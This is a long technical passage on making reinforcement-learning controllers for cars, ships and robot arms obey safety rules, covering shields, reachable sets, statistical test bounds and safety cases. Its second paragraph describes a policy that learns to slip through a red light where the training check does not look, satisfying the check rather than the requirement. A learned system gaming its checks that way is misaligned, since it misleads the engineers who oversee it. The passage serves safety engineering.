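The easiest failure to recognise is a policy that stands still. It has a perfect safety record and an average speed near zero, often because the penalty is so large that standing still always earns more reward than driving. A policy can also keep the car moving without completing its task. In Yan and colleagues' study, one baseline, in which a rule-based driver takes over when the policy seems unsafe, completed 97.8 per cent of its exit runs without a collision but took the exit in only 0.10 per cent of them. Safety figures are therefore incomplete without a completion rate. In Lagrangian training, a multiplier that keeps rising while the cost stays above the limit may mean that no policy can do the task within the limit.

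A policy may also follow a rule only where the training program checks it. Suppose the program checks for a red light only when the front bumper crosses the line. A car that creeps over the line just before the light changes can drive on through the red without a penalty, and the training records will show almost no violations. A second engineer can find such cases by writing an independent check from the original requirement and running it on the same recordings. If the training program counts violations in 0.1 per cent of approaches and the independent check finds them in 4 per cent, the policy has learned to satisfy the program's check rather than the requirement.

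Violations that cluster in rare situations, such as approaches to a light half hidden behind a truck, are harder to spot because they barely change the average. Yan and colleagues' system had no collisions in ordinary traffic on a multi-lane road, but collided in 13.4 per cent of runs when neighbouring cars forced their way in. Sorting violations by situation, as engineers do to find missing exceptions in a formula, also reveals these clusters. A situation that arose only five times in training probably needs more simulated examples before its violation rate is reliable.

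## Blocking forbidden actions during training and operation

Rewards and cost limits can make violations rare but can't rule them out. For a rule that allows no violation, developers usually add a shield, a component outside the policy that checks each action before the machine carries it out and blocks or replaces any that would break the specification.

Proving that the trained policy itself never breaks the rule is impractical for a car, as Krasowski (2024) explains in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*. The proof would have to cover every possible traffic situation, and engineers would have to repeat it whenever training changed the policy. A shield only has to determine which actions are safe in the present situation, and this check doesn't depend on how the policy works. It can also operate from the first training step, when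 the policy still acts at random.

### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts shields into three designs. Suppose a car is approaching a cyclist and accelerating is unsafe, but the car's policy would accelerate with a probability of 50 per cent, hold its speed with 30 per cent and brake with 20 per cent.

- **Masking** acts before the choice. The shield checks every available action, sets the probability of the unsafe ones to zero and scales up the rest. The policy then picks from what remains.
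- **Replacement** acts after the choice. The shield checks only the action that the policy picked. If it is unsafe, the shield substitutes a fixed fallback, such as braking, or a random safe action.
- **Projection** also acts after the choice, but it substitutes the safe action closest to the one the policy picked. If the policy asks for an acceleration of 2 m/s² and the safe maximum is 0.5 m/s², the car accelerates at 0.5 m/s².

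With only the three actions in the example, the car would behave as follows:

| Design | Accelerate | Hold speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Masking | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Replacement by braking | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Replacement by a random safe action | 0% | 55% | 45% |
| Projection | 0% | 80% | 20% |

These differences affect training because a policy learns from the actions it experiences. Masking preserves the policy's preferences among the remaining actions. Replacing forbidden actions with a fallback exposes the policy to a lot of braking, while random replacement makes it try safe actions more evenly. Projection keeps the machine at the edge of what is safe, and Krasowski and colleagues found that this often left very few safe actions at the next step.

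The designs also differ in the computing they need. With masking, the shield has to check every action, which is practical when the list of actions is short. For continuous actions such as steering angles, Krasowski and colleagues could offer only a restricted form of masking. Replacement only has to find one safe alternative. Projection solves an optimisation problem at every intervention. Small numerical errors can leave that problem without a solution, so projection also needs a fallback.

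Developers using replacement or projection must also decide what to record when the shield intervenes. Suppose the policy chose to accelerate towards a cyclist and the shield braked instead. If the training data pair "accelerate" with the harmless result of braking, the policy may learn that accelerating towards cyclists is safe. Recording "brake" is accurate, but some learning algorithms assume that every recorded action came from the current policy. A third option is to record "accelerate" and subtract a penalty from the reward for the intervention.

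Krasowski and colleagues compared the designs on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone, with five learning algorithms and ten repetitions of each. All the shields prevented every violation, while the unshielded policies still broke the limits after their performance had levelled off. On the drone task, replacement gave the highest reward on average, and penalising interventions gave the best performance and the fewest interventions. Replacement with a penalty is therefore a reasonable first choice, though both tasks are much simpler than driving.

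### How a shield determines which actions are safe

A shield has to check more than the immediate result of an action. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a wall one metre away hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore assumes, in its 2025 definition of provable safety, that from every safe state there is a sequence of actions that keeps all later states safe. Exact calculations are usually too slow, so shields use approximations that may reject a safe action but never approve an unsafe one.

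One method calculates reachable sets. A pedestrian's reachable set contains every place the pedestrian could be after a given time. If the pedestrian moves at no more than 2 m/s, the set after 1.5 seconds is a circle with a radius of 3 metres. The shield calculates the space that the car would occupy at the same moments and rejects the action if the two overlap. The shield doesn't need to predict which way the pedestrian will go. But the radius grows to 8 metres after four seconds, enough to block most streets, so looking further ahead makes the shield more cautious. When the car is following another, the shield can use a simpler check, such as whether the car keeps the minimum gap defined by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

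Control barrier functions take a different approach. The engineer defines a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary, and requires every action to satisfy

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The closer the machine is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. If h is the distance to an obstacle and α is 0.5 per second, a car may approach at 5 m/s from 10 metres away and at 1 m/s from two metres. This suits projection, since the condition sets a simple limit on the action.

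The function also has to match what the machine can do. In the same example, the speed limit at a distance of 40 metres is 20 m/s. A car travelling at that speed would have to start braking at 10 m/s² to stay within the limit, which it couldn't do on a wet road. Krasowski and colleagues note that suitable functions are hard to find, especially when obstacles move.

A verified fallback manoeuvre can turn either kind of check into a lasting guarantee. The shield repeats these steps:

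1. Start in a safe state, such as standing still.
2. Calculate the policy's next movement, and a fallback that would bring the machine from the end of that movement to a safe state.
3. If both pass the check, carry out the movement and store the fallback.
4. If either fails, carry out the fallback stored in the previous round.

The machine moves only while it has a tested way to stop, so each safe step leads to another.

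### A robot arm approaching a person

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) built a shield of this kind for a robot arm. The shield checks the arm's movement every 4 milliseconds and assumes that no part of a person moves faster than 2 m/s. The other numbers in this example are illustrative.

An arm moves towards a person at 1 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it stops in 0.2 seconds over 10 centimetres. Before approving another 4 milliseconds at full speed, the shield calculates the separation it needs:

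- the arm's next movement, 0.004 m
- the arm's braking distance, 0.100 m
- the person's movement in 0.204 seconds at 2 m/s, 0.408 m
- an allowance for measurement error, 0.050 m

The total is 0.562 metres. The person is walking towards the arm at 1.2 m/s from 1.5 metres away, so the gap closes at 2.2 m/s.

| Time | Gap | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.500 m | The arm continues |
| 0.200 s | 1.060 m | The arm continues |
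| 0.424 s | 0.567 m | The arm continues |
| 0.428 s | 0.558 m | The check fails and the arm starts its stored stop |
| 0.628 s | 0.218 m | The arm is at rest |

The person is still 22 centimetres away when the arm stops. Even if they had lunged at 2 m/s when braking began, they would still have been about 6 centimetres away. If the camera images were 0.1 seconds old, the person could already be another 20 centimetres closer, so the shield would have to intervene at 0.76 metres.

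Once a simple shield begins stopping a robot arm, it completes the stop. Thumm and Althoff's shield calculates a new movement at every check, so the arm can resume its task as soon as its path is clear.

### Ships that obey the rules of the sea

The clearest demonstration that a shield can enforce legal rules during learning comes from shipping. In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) trained policies to steer a simulated 175-metre container ship under the international rules for preventing collisions at sea.

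They wrote five of these rules in temporal logic. Three cover a ship that must give way when it is crossing another's path, meeting it head-on or overtaking it. The fourth requires the ship with priority to keep its course and speed so that the other can plan around it. The fifth requires a last-minute manoeuvre if the other ship fails to give way. This emergency rule ranks highest, and the rule to keep course and speed ranks lowest.

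The policy chooses from 49 actions, mostly combinations of acceleration and turning rate, and the shield masks those that the current rule forbids. If no rule applies, every normal action is available. A ship with priority can only hold its course and speed. A ship that must give way has to turn by at least 20 degrees within 40 seconds, so that the other crew notices. The shield searches for manoeuvres of up to 200 seconds that start with such a turn, stay clear of the other ship's predicted path and end with the ships no longer on a collision course. It allows only turns that begin one of these manoeuvres.

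For these rules, the shield assumes that the other ship will keep its course and speed. It also calculates everywhere the other ship could be during the next three minutes. If holding course could lead to a collision, an emergency controller takes over and steers behind the other ship, turns away by 90 degrees or accelerates out of its path.

Krasowski and Althoff compared the shielded policy with an ordinary policy and with one whose reward also penalised breaking the rules. They trained each type ten times and tested it on 600 critical encounters not used in training.

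| Policy | Reached its goal | Collided | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Rules in the reward | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Trained with the shield | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |
| Ordinary, shield added after training | 44.0% | 0% | 0 |
| Rules in the reward, shield added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |

Putting the rules in the reward barely reduced the violations, while the shield eliminated them. The shielded policy reached its goal almost as often as the ordinary one, but its runs took longer on average (647 seconds compared with 566). The violation count uses the same rules that the shield enforces, so the absence of violations mainly confirms that the software worked as designed. The absence of collisions is more informative, because Krasowski and Althoff had not proved that the emergency manoeuvre would always succeed.

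The last two rows matter most to a developer. Adding the shield after training roughly halved the success rate, probably because it forced the ship into situations that the policy had rarely or never encountered. In 49 encounters taken from recorded traffic off the US coast, the success rate fell by only about two to five percentage points because these encounters were easier. A shield meant for operation should therefore also be active during training.

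The simulation left out many of the difficulties of seafaring. It included only two ships because the rules can impose contradictory duties when there are more. The policy received the other ship's exact position and speed, and that ship never reacted. The law requires a ship in an emergency to minimise the risk of collision but doesn't define how, so the researchers had to supply their own interpretation.

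### Road vehicles

The closest road studies enforce collision avoidance instead of a wider set of traffic laws. Thumm and Althoff describe a 2020 study, also by Krasowski's group, in which a shield used reachable sets to mask unsafe actions on a motorway. The policy avoided all collisions and learned faster than without the shield. A 2022 study from the same group applied masking to urban driving. *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025) applies projection to a whole planned path instead of a single action.

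The list of actions affects how well a masked policy drives. Krasowski and colleagues describe a comparison in which a policy with only three actions reached its goal less often than one that used projection and could choose any value. A short list is quick to check, but it may leave out the gentle correction a situation needs.

Tests on real vehicles are rare. Of the 18 driving studies in the survey by Krasowski and colleagues, two included physical experiments. One used F1TENTH, a model racing car about a tenth of full size. Krasowski reports that hardware tests confirmed that two of her approaches run fast enough for real-time use. However, tests on a model car can't show whether the assumptions about pedestrians and other drivers hold on a public road.

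### Robot arms near people

Thumm and Althoff's policy chooses a new target for the arm five times a second, while the shield checks the movement 250 times a second, so it can react between the policy's decisions. They tested the system in simulation with a recording of a person walking up to a table and using a wrench, varying the person's position and timing.

When its goals were random, the arm hit the person in about 20 per cent of runs without the shield and in none with it. It reached its goal in about 65 per cent of runs either way. In another 10 per cent, the simulated person walked into the stationary arm, which the researchers count as safe. The rest ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the goal.

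In a second test, the person stood in the arm's direct path. The unshielded policy collided in almost every run in the first half of training and never learned to reach the goal. The shielded policy learned to move around the person. Each collision ended the run, so the shield also gave the policy more time to practise. But all the runs used the same recording, and the simulated person never reacted to the arm.

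*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* relaxes the earlier requirement that the arm stop before any contact. Its shield lets the arm touch a person if the arm's kinetic energy is below the pain and injury thresholds for the body part it touches. An arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms carries 2.5 joules at 1 m/s but only 0.1 joules at 0.2 m/s, so the arm may only need to slow down where the earlier shield would have stopped it. The paper reports that the robot performs significantly better than with earlier methods.

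*X-Safe* (2026) describes a masking method that works with different robot arms, and includes tests on real hardware. It reports that the method reduces performance less than other shields do. But the guarantee is probabilistic and applies only when the surroundings are nearly still, so it wouldn't cover a worker who walks up to the arm.

Althoff co-wrote the survey, the ship study and both studies of robot arms near people. Tests by other groups, using real workers' movements, would strengthen the case for these shields.

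### A certified controller around a learned policy

Factories usually rely on a simpler kind of shield. The learned policy runs on an ordinary computer and sends movement commands to the robot. A separate safety controller, certified to the required performance level, has its own inputs, such as a laser scanner on the floor and sensors in the robot's joints. It checks the robot's speed, position and distance from people against fixed limits. If the robot breaks a limit, the controller slows or stops it, whatever the policy has commanded.

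The advantage is that retraining the policy doesn't change the certified component, but the integrator still has to reassess hazards that the controller can't measure. The controller may enforce the right distance while the policy swings a sharp part towards the operator's face or releases a heavy one too early.

Research shields don't automatically qualify for this role. Thumm and Althoff's software averages 0.5 milliseconds per check on a laptop, but a certified function needs a guaranteed maximum time per check and protection against hardware faults. A factory could place such a shield between the policy and the certified controller. The shield would slow the arm smoothly, and the controller would intervene only if that failed.

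This arrangement can also save production time. If each stop by the certified controller takes five seconds and the policy causes 100 stops a shift, the station loses more than eight minutes a shift. A policy trained in a simulator without the controller is likely to cause many stops, for the same reason that the ships performed badly when the shield was introduced late. The simulator should therefore include the controller's limits and its delay before restarting.

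### What the guarantee assumes

A shield's guarantee holds only if the machine perceives its surroundings correctly. If the camera system misses a crouching worker, the shield treats that space as empty and approves movements towards it. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the perception system therefore needs its own proof that its errors stay within known bounds. Late data cause a similar problem. Cano Córdoba developed shields that allow for delayed observations and tested them in a driving simulator.

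The second assumption is that other people stay within the limits set for them. In the earlier example, a person who lunged at 3 m/s would cover 60 centimetres while the arm was stopping and reach it before it stopped. Raising the limit to 3 m/s would account for this case, but the arm would then have to brake sooner for everyone.

The model of the machine must also be accurate. If worn brakes slow the arm at only 3 m/s² instead of 5, it needs a third of a second and 17 centimetres to stop. Even the person walking at 1.2 m/s would then touch it just before it stopped. Engineers can detect such errors by comparing each recorded stop with the model's prediction. Some shields make this comparison continuously, and they should raise an alarm as soon as a stop takes longer than the model allows.

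Many guarantees also exclude harm that the machine could not have prevented. For example, a person can walk into a stationary robot, or another car can hit an automated vehicle that has stopped. The people who set the requirement should know about this exclusion before they accept a claim that safety is "guaranteed".

### Objections to shields

A shield can be so cautious that the machine becomes useless. Krasowski gives the example of a car whose only provably safe action is to stand still at a junction. Developers can reduce this risk by assuming that others normally follow the rules and preparing for the worst only over a short period, as in the ship study. The machine will still lose some performance, because it can't take shortcuts that the rules forbid.

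A policy may also come to rely on its shield. If the shield always brakes in time, the policy may not learn to brake. Penalising interventions helps, as the drone experiments showed, but may not eliminate them. The ship policy lost points whenever the emergency controller acted, yet the controller was still active in 6 per cent of time steps. Developers can measure this reliance by switching the shield off in the simulator. Some reliance is acceptable if the shield is as dependable as the rule requires. Reliance is dangerous if the policy and the shield use the same camera, since one missed detection would make both fail.

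The most serious objection is that stopping can itself cause harm. Suppose two cars are travelling 15 metres apart at 25 m/s, and the driver behind reacts after one second and brakes at 7 m/s². If a shield makes the car in front brake at 8 m/s², the other car hits it. If the car in front brakes at 4 m/s² instead, the gap shrinks by less than 5 metres. But it then needs 78 metres to stop instead of 39, so the shield has to account for the traffic behind and act much earlier.

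The fallback therefore needs as much scrutiny as the policy. A car's fallback on a motorway might be to slow down gradually and pull onto the hard shoulder. A robot arm that stops while pressing a worker's hand against a table keeps the hand trapped, so its fallback must also release the pressure.

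## Verifying the trained policy and arguing that it meets its requirements

After training, engineers have to show that the policy meets its requirements. A shield ensures that the system follows the rules it enforces, as long as its assumptions about sensors, brakes and people hold, but meeting the other requirements depends on the policy. Evidence can come from a mathematical proof, a search for failures, simulation, a test track or public roads. Proofs support the strongest claims, but only about simplified models, and tests of the real machine cover few situations. Most projects therefore need several kinds of evidence.

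### What each method can establish

| Method | What a good result shows | Rules it suits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof over all states | The policy never breaks the rule in the model | Rules about a few measured quantities, such as a following distance | The model leaves out most of the world |
| Counterexample search | A determined search found no violation | Rules with a numerical margin | It gives no violation rate |
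| Statistical testing in simulation | The violation rate is probably below a limit | Any rule that a program can check | The simulator may be wrong |
| Track tests | The real machine complied in staged cases | Rules about one or two road users, such as stopping for a pedestrian | There is time for only a few cases |
| Road tests | The real machine complied in ordinary traffic | Rules that apply many times a day, such as stopping at red lights | Rare situations hardly occur, and failures can injure people |

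To prove that a policy keeps a rule, a program can divide all possible situations into small cells and calculate which actions the network could output in each. The rule holds if all of these actions lead only to cells where the policy still keeps it. A rule about following distance involves a gap and two speeds. Dividing each into 100 intervals gives a million cells, which a computer can handle. Adding another vehicle, described by two coordinates, a speed and a heading, raises the number to 10¹⁴. Policies that use camera images are also hard to verify because nobody can define mathematically which images contain a pedestrian. Proofs are therefore most practical for small policies with a few measured inputs, and for the checks inside a shield.

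In a counterexample search, a program varies the test conditions to make the robustness as low as possible. Suppose a car ends up 6 metres behind a vehicle that cuts in 30 metres ahead, and 2 metres behind one that cuts in 20 metres ahead. The program then tries shorter gaps and higher closing speeds until the car hits the other vehicle or the cut-in is so close that the regulation no longer requires the car to avoid it. One collision within the range covered by the regulation proves that the policy breaks the rule, and gives the developers a recording to work from. If the program finds no violations, engineers can't infer a violation rate from that, because the search doesn't sample situations in proportion to how often they occur on the road. The search also works poorly for yes-or-no predicates, because they give the program no margin to reduce.

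### How many clean tests a claim needs

If a policy breaks a rule with probability p in each encounter, the chance of n independent encounters without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that a car illegally passes fewer than one stopped school bus in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 encounters without a violation. If they plan in advance to allow some violations, they need more encounters:

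| Violations allowed | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

A good policy can also fail such a test. If its true rate is one violation in 100,000 encounters, ten times better than required, it still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one violation in 30,000 encounters. Developers who expect this may prefer a longer test that allows one or two violations.

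These numbers soon become impractical on the road. If a robotaxi meets a stopped school bus once in 200 hours, 30,000 encounters take 6 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 5,000 hours a year, would need more than 14 months. Showing by driving alone that the same fleet meets the EU's indicative rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would take six years without a death.

Physical tests are more practical in a factory. A rig that moves a dummy towards a robot arm every 30 seconds can complete 30,000 tests in 250 hours. But if the dummy always approaches from the same side in the same light, the tests provide little evidence of how the robot will respond to a worker who crouches behind a bench.

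### When 30,000 tests count for much less

The 3-divided-by-n rule assumes independent trials, but simulated tests are often variations on the same scene. Suppose an engineer generates 30,000 approaches by varying the speed and the light in 300 junction scenes. If the policy always succeeds or always fails in a given scene, the test has only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 violation in 100 approaches.

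Results within a scene are usually only partly alike. Statisticians then divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per scene and ρ is the correlation between results in the same scene. With 100 trials per scene and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so the 30,000 trials are equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 900. A test report should therefore state the number of scenes as well as the number of trials.

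Software updates weaken the inference because the bound applies only to the version that engineers tested. Retraining can change the policy's behaviour in any situation, and a company that updates its software every month will never collect 14 months of encounters with one version. It can rerun the simulated tests on each update, but developers who see the same tests repeatedly will start to tune the policy to them. Testing many versions also makes a lucky pass more likely. If 20 successive versions each have a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass the 30,000-encounter test. Assessors should therefore ask how many versions failed before one passed.

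A policy that passes every simulated test can still violate its requirements in the real world if the simulator is unrealistic. Suppose dirt or branches partly hide 2 per cent of real stop arms, and the policy misses one in ten of those. Its true violation rate is then at least 1 in 500, but a simulator with only clean, visible stop arms will show none of these violations. To look for differences between the simulator and reality, engineers can stage the same cases in the simulator and on a track and compare when the car starts to brake.

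### Making rare events more frequent

Most simulated driving is uneventful and says little about how a policy handles danger. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent and then corrects the result for the change. If P(x) is the natural probability of an episode x and q(x) is its probability in the test, each crash counts as P(x)/q(x) of a crash:

$$\text{crash rate} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)} \times \text{crash}_i$$

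where crash_i is 1 if episode i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in one episode in 100,000, and the policy crashes in a fifth of them. In ordinary simulation, 20 crashes would take about 10 million episodes. If the simulator puts a dangerous cut-in into every tenth episode, 1,000 episodes produce about 20 crashes. Each counts as 0.0001 of a crash, which gives the correct rate of 2 in a million.

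The correction depends on knowing the natural frequency. If dangerous cut-ins really occur in one episode in 10,000, the estimate is ten times too low. The method also doesn't speed up testing for kinds of danger that the simulator doesn't make more frequent.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, use this method in a testing scheme for independent assessors. The scheme treats the vehicle's software as a black box, so it works for a learned policy as well as conventional code. Its Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test, with separate cases for skills such as responding to a cut-in. The other part, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates the crash rate over whole trips in simulated traffic.

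For the competency test, the researchers rank cases by how hard the vehicle has to brake to avoid a collision, compared with how hard human drivers brake in the same situation. They leave out trivial and impossible cases and sample the riskiest of the remaining cases most densely. A vehicle that passes every case is certified at a stated confidence level, such as 95 per cent. This confidence level assumes that a vehicle which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and in the cut-in example the researchers set that probability to 1. A 95 per cent confidence level here is not the same as a 95 per cent bound on a violation rate.

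For the trip test, a program looks for the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. To estimate which manoeuvres are dangerous, the program uses a model of human driving in place of the vehicle being tested. This is a weakness when testing learned policies, which may fail in situations that people find easy.

### What the Michigan tests found

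The team, based mainly at the University of Michigan, tried the scheme on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). Autoware passed six of the 14 competency tests. It had no collisions when following a vehicle, responding to cut-ins or stopping for pedestrians at a crosswalk, though it overreacted in 81 per cent of the cut-in cases. It failed the other eight, some by a wide margin:

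| Situation | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle entering the lane | 71% |
| Other vehicle turning left | 56% |
| Other vehicle merging into a roundabout | 46% |
| Right turn | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 7% |
| Other vehicle turning right | 3% |
| Unprotected left turn | 3% |

Autoware also made the right decision in all 40 traffic-light cases, which were the only cases that tested compliance with a traffic law. If these had been a random sample of approaches to traffic lights, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the violation rate would be about 7 in 100. A developer would need about 300,000 approaches without a violation to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below a limit of one in 100,000.

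In about 3,500 simulated laps of a test site, Autoware had an estimated crash rate of 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash in about 330 miles. The average for human drivers is 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, about a thousandth of that. Ordinary simulation is enough to measure a rate as high as Autoware's, since it would produce ten crashes in about 3,300 miles. Importance sampling becomes useful for systems closer to human performance.

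The simulated human drivers crashed at almost the real rate, 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ per mile. This match is weaker evidence for the simulator's accuracy because the researchers had adjusted the drivers' error rates to fit real crash statistics. They also gave Autoware the true positions of other road users, so its crash rate doesn't include crashes caused by failing to detect them.

The individual failures were at least as useful as the rate. In one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck when another vehicle encroached slightly as it entered, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. Liu and colleagues reported this to the developers, who fixed it. This is evidence against assuming that a vehicle which passes one case will pass similar ones. In other crashes, Autoware had the right of way and didn't brake for an aggressive driver until that driver was in its path. A test that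 checked only compliance with priority rules would have passed this behaviour.

On a physical track, the team tested a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving against robotic platforms carrying a dummy car and a dummy child. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five with each dummy. The team presented this as a demonstration that such tests are feasible, and ten passes without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. (With so few cases, the exact formula gives a smaller upper bound than 3 divided by n.) Tesla has since moved on to version 14, and the ten passes are not reliable evidence of how that version would perform.

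### A statistical guarantee for temporal-logic rules

The same mathematics works for rules in temporal logic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (Krasowski, Akella and colleagues, 2023) describes running a controller N times from random starting conditions and recording its lowest robustness. If more than a fraction ε of all possible runs scored lower than this, the chance that N independent runs would all miss them is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. Therefore, at least a fraction 1 − ε of runs will score no worse than the worst recorded run, with a confidence of at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

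Their robot has to reach a goal and, when a collision threatens, evade a moving obstacle by turning in a prescribed direction. Shields for continuous actions usually keep a machine inside or outside a region, which isn't enough for a rule that prescribes a manoeuvre. (The ships described earlier did have to make prescribed turns, but their shield selected from a list of 49 actions.) The method has three steps:

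1. Test a hand-written controller while adding random disturbances, within fixed bounds, to its commands.
2. Train a policy to adjust those commands within the same bounds, with a reward for getting closer to the goal.
3. Repeat the test with the trained policy.

The last step is necessary because a policy behaves differently from random disturbances. In the experiment, the policy mostly chose adjustments at the edge of the allowed range.

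None of the 50 test runs with the trained policy broke the rule. This gives 92.3 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of runs comply, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.923. By the same formula, showing with 95 per cent confidence that at most one run in 10,000 breaks the rule would take about 30,000 runs without a violation.

Runs that break the rule score −1, and all others score higher the closer they get to the goal and the sooner they finish, so the lowest score, 0.221, doesn't measure a safety margin. Training raised the average score only from 0.76 to 0.78. The policy could change the speed by only 0.002 m/s and the turning rate by 0.01 radians per second. Wider bounds might have allowed more improvement but would have made verification harder. Krasowski and colleagues also ran the policy on a small real robot. Their guarantee assumes that the system's behaviour doesn't change over time,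 so it no longer applies once the brakes wear or the software changes.

### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

Tests are more convincing when the project plans them before anyone knows the results. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a process from the University of York that produces the evidence and the argument together. It adapts an earlier York method for supervised learning. The paper's example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in zones that could damage its load.

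1. Safety scoping. A hazard analysis and knowledge of the task lead to three requirements. The vehicle must reach its goal with energy left with a probability of at least 0.6, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and respect a collision limit of 0.1.
2. Safety requirements for the learned component. Here the team would normally translate the requirements into terms the developers can use. Because the policy controls the whole vehicle, the team considers them clear enough and leaves them unchanged.
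3. Data management. Since a learning vehicle generates its own data, the team assesses the simulator, checking that it is accurate and covers the operating conditions. It writes a training plan and an internal test plan. An independent team writes a verification plan, which the developers don't see while they build the system.
4. Model learning. The policy turns 48 sensor readings into two wheel speeds. It earns points for getting closer to the goal and loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The developers test it in 1,000 random trials.
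5. Model verification. The independent team runs 500 random trials and another 250 that start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also builds a simplified probabilistic model from 5,000 further trials and checks the requirements on that.
6. Deployment. Engineers test the policy within the whole delivery system and log the sequences of actions that lead to failures. They might find, for example, that the vehicle has learned to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous for some loads.

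The policy in the example never reached the sixth stage. Its results up to that point were:

| Requirement | Developers' trials | Independent random trials | Trials near the obstacle | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60% arrive with energy left | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| At most 20 steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| At most 10% collide | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

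The policy passed every general test but did not meet the first two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise going back to the third stage to reconsider the training and test plans. The developers' own trials had shown no sign of this problem, which supports keeping the verification plan hidden from them.

The passes on arrival are uncertain. With 602 arrivals in 1,000 trials, the true arrival rate could be as low as about 58 per cent. If the true rate is 60.2 per cent, showing that it exceeds 60 per cent would take roughly 160,000 trials. The failure near the obstacle is also uncertain, because a policy that succeeds exactly 60 per cent of the time would do this badly in about one in four sets of 250 trials.

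The requirement limits time in unsafe zones to 20 steps on each mission, but the team reported an average across missions. As with cost limits, the average can be within the limit even when some missions exceed it, so the team would need to report the share of missions that do.

The collision requirement is harder to interpret because it doesn't specify what its probability of 0.1 applies to. The vehicle must "not collide with the obstacle on any mission", which the team takes to mean that at most 10 per cent of missions may end in a collision. Read literally, the requirement could mean that the vehicle avoids a collision only 10 per cent of the time. It could also set a limit for each kind of mission, including those that start near the obstacle. For those missions, 19 collisions in 250 trials give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 11 per cent, so the trials don't show that the policy meets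 the limit. The requirement could even mean at most a 10 per cent chance of any collision over the vehicle's whole working life. If that life is 100 missions, the limit is only about 0.1 per cent per mission, and the policy's collision rate is more than 50 times higher.

The second stage could have caught this ambiguity, but it left the wording unchanged. The printed formulas also contain an error. They number a collision as state 2 and arrival as state 3, so as printed they require a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions and arrival in at most 10 per cent. The reported results suggest that the software used the right numbers, but checking one recorded collision against the printed formula would have revealed the error.

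Model checking alone doesn't establish that the trained policy meets its requirements. The simplified model's states include the distance to the obstacle but not the vehicle's direction, so driving towards the obstacle and driving away from it can be the same state. The checking is exact, but the probabilities it uses are estimates from simulated trials.

### Linking each requirement to evidence

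A safety case combines such results into an argument that someone outside the project can examine. UN Regulation No. 185 would require one for automated vehicles. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) describes the usual way to build one. The developer states a claim, defines its terms and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Many developers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which shows claims, reasoning, context and evidence as linked boxes.

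For the claim that a robotaxi stops at red lights, part of the argument might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The formula matches the law | Lawyers' decisions on test cases | An exception that nobody listed |
| The car detects red lights | Detection tests sorted by weather and visibility | Very few tests with half-hidden lights |
| The policy stops for a light it has detected | 30,000 clean simulated approaches | All the approaches come from 300 scenes |
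| The simulated car brakes like the real one | The same 100 stops in both | Longer real stops on wet roads |
| The cars run the tested software | Version records | An update after the tests |

Hawkins recommends separating the argument about risk from the reasons for trusting its evidence. When developers mix the two, readers can lose track of which hazards the system controls and how. In the table, the claim about simulated braking belongs with the reasons for trusting the evidence.

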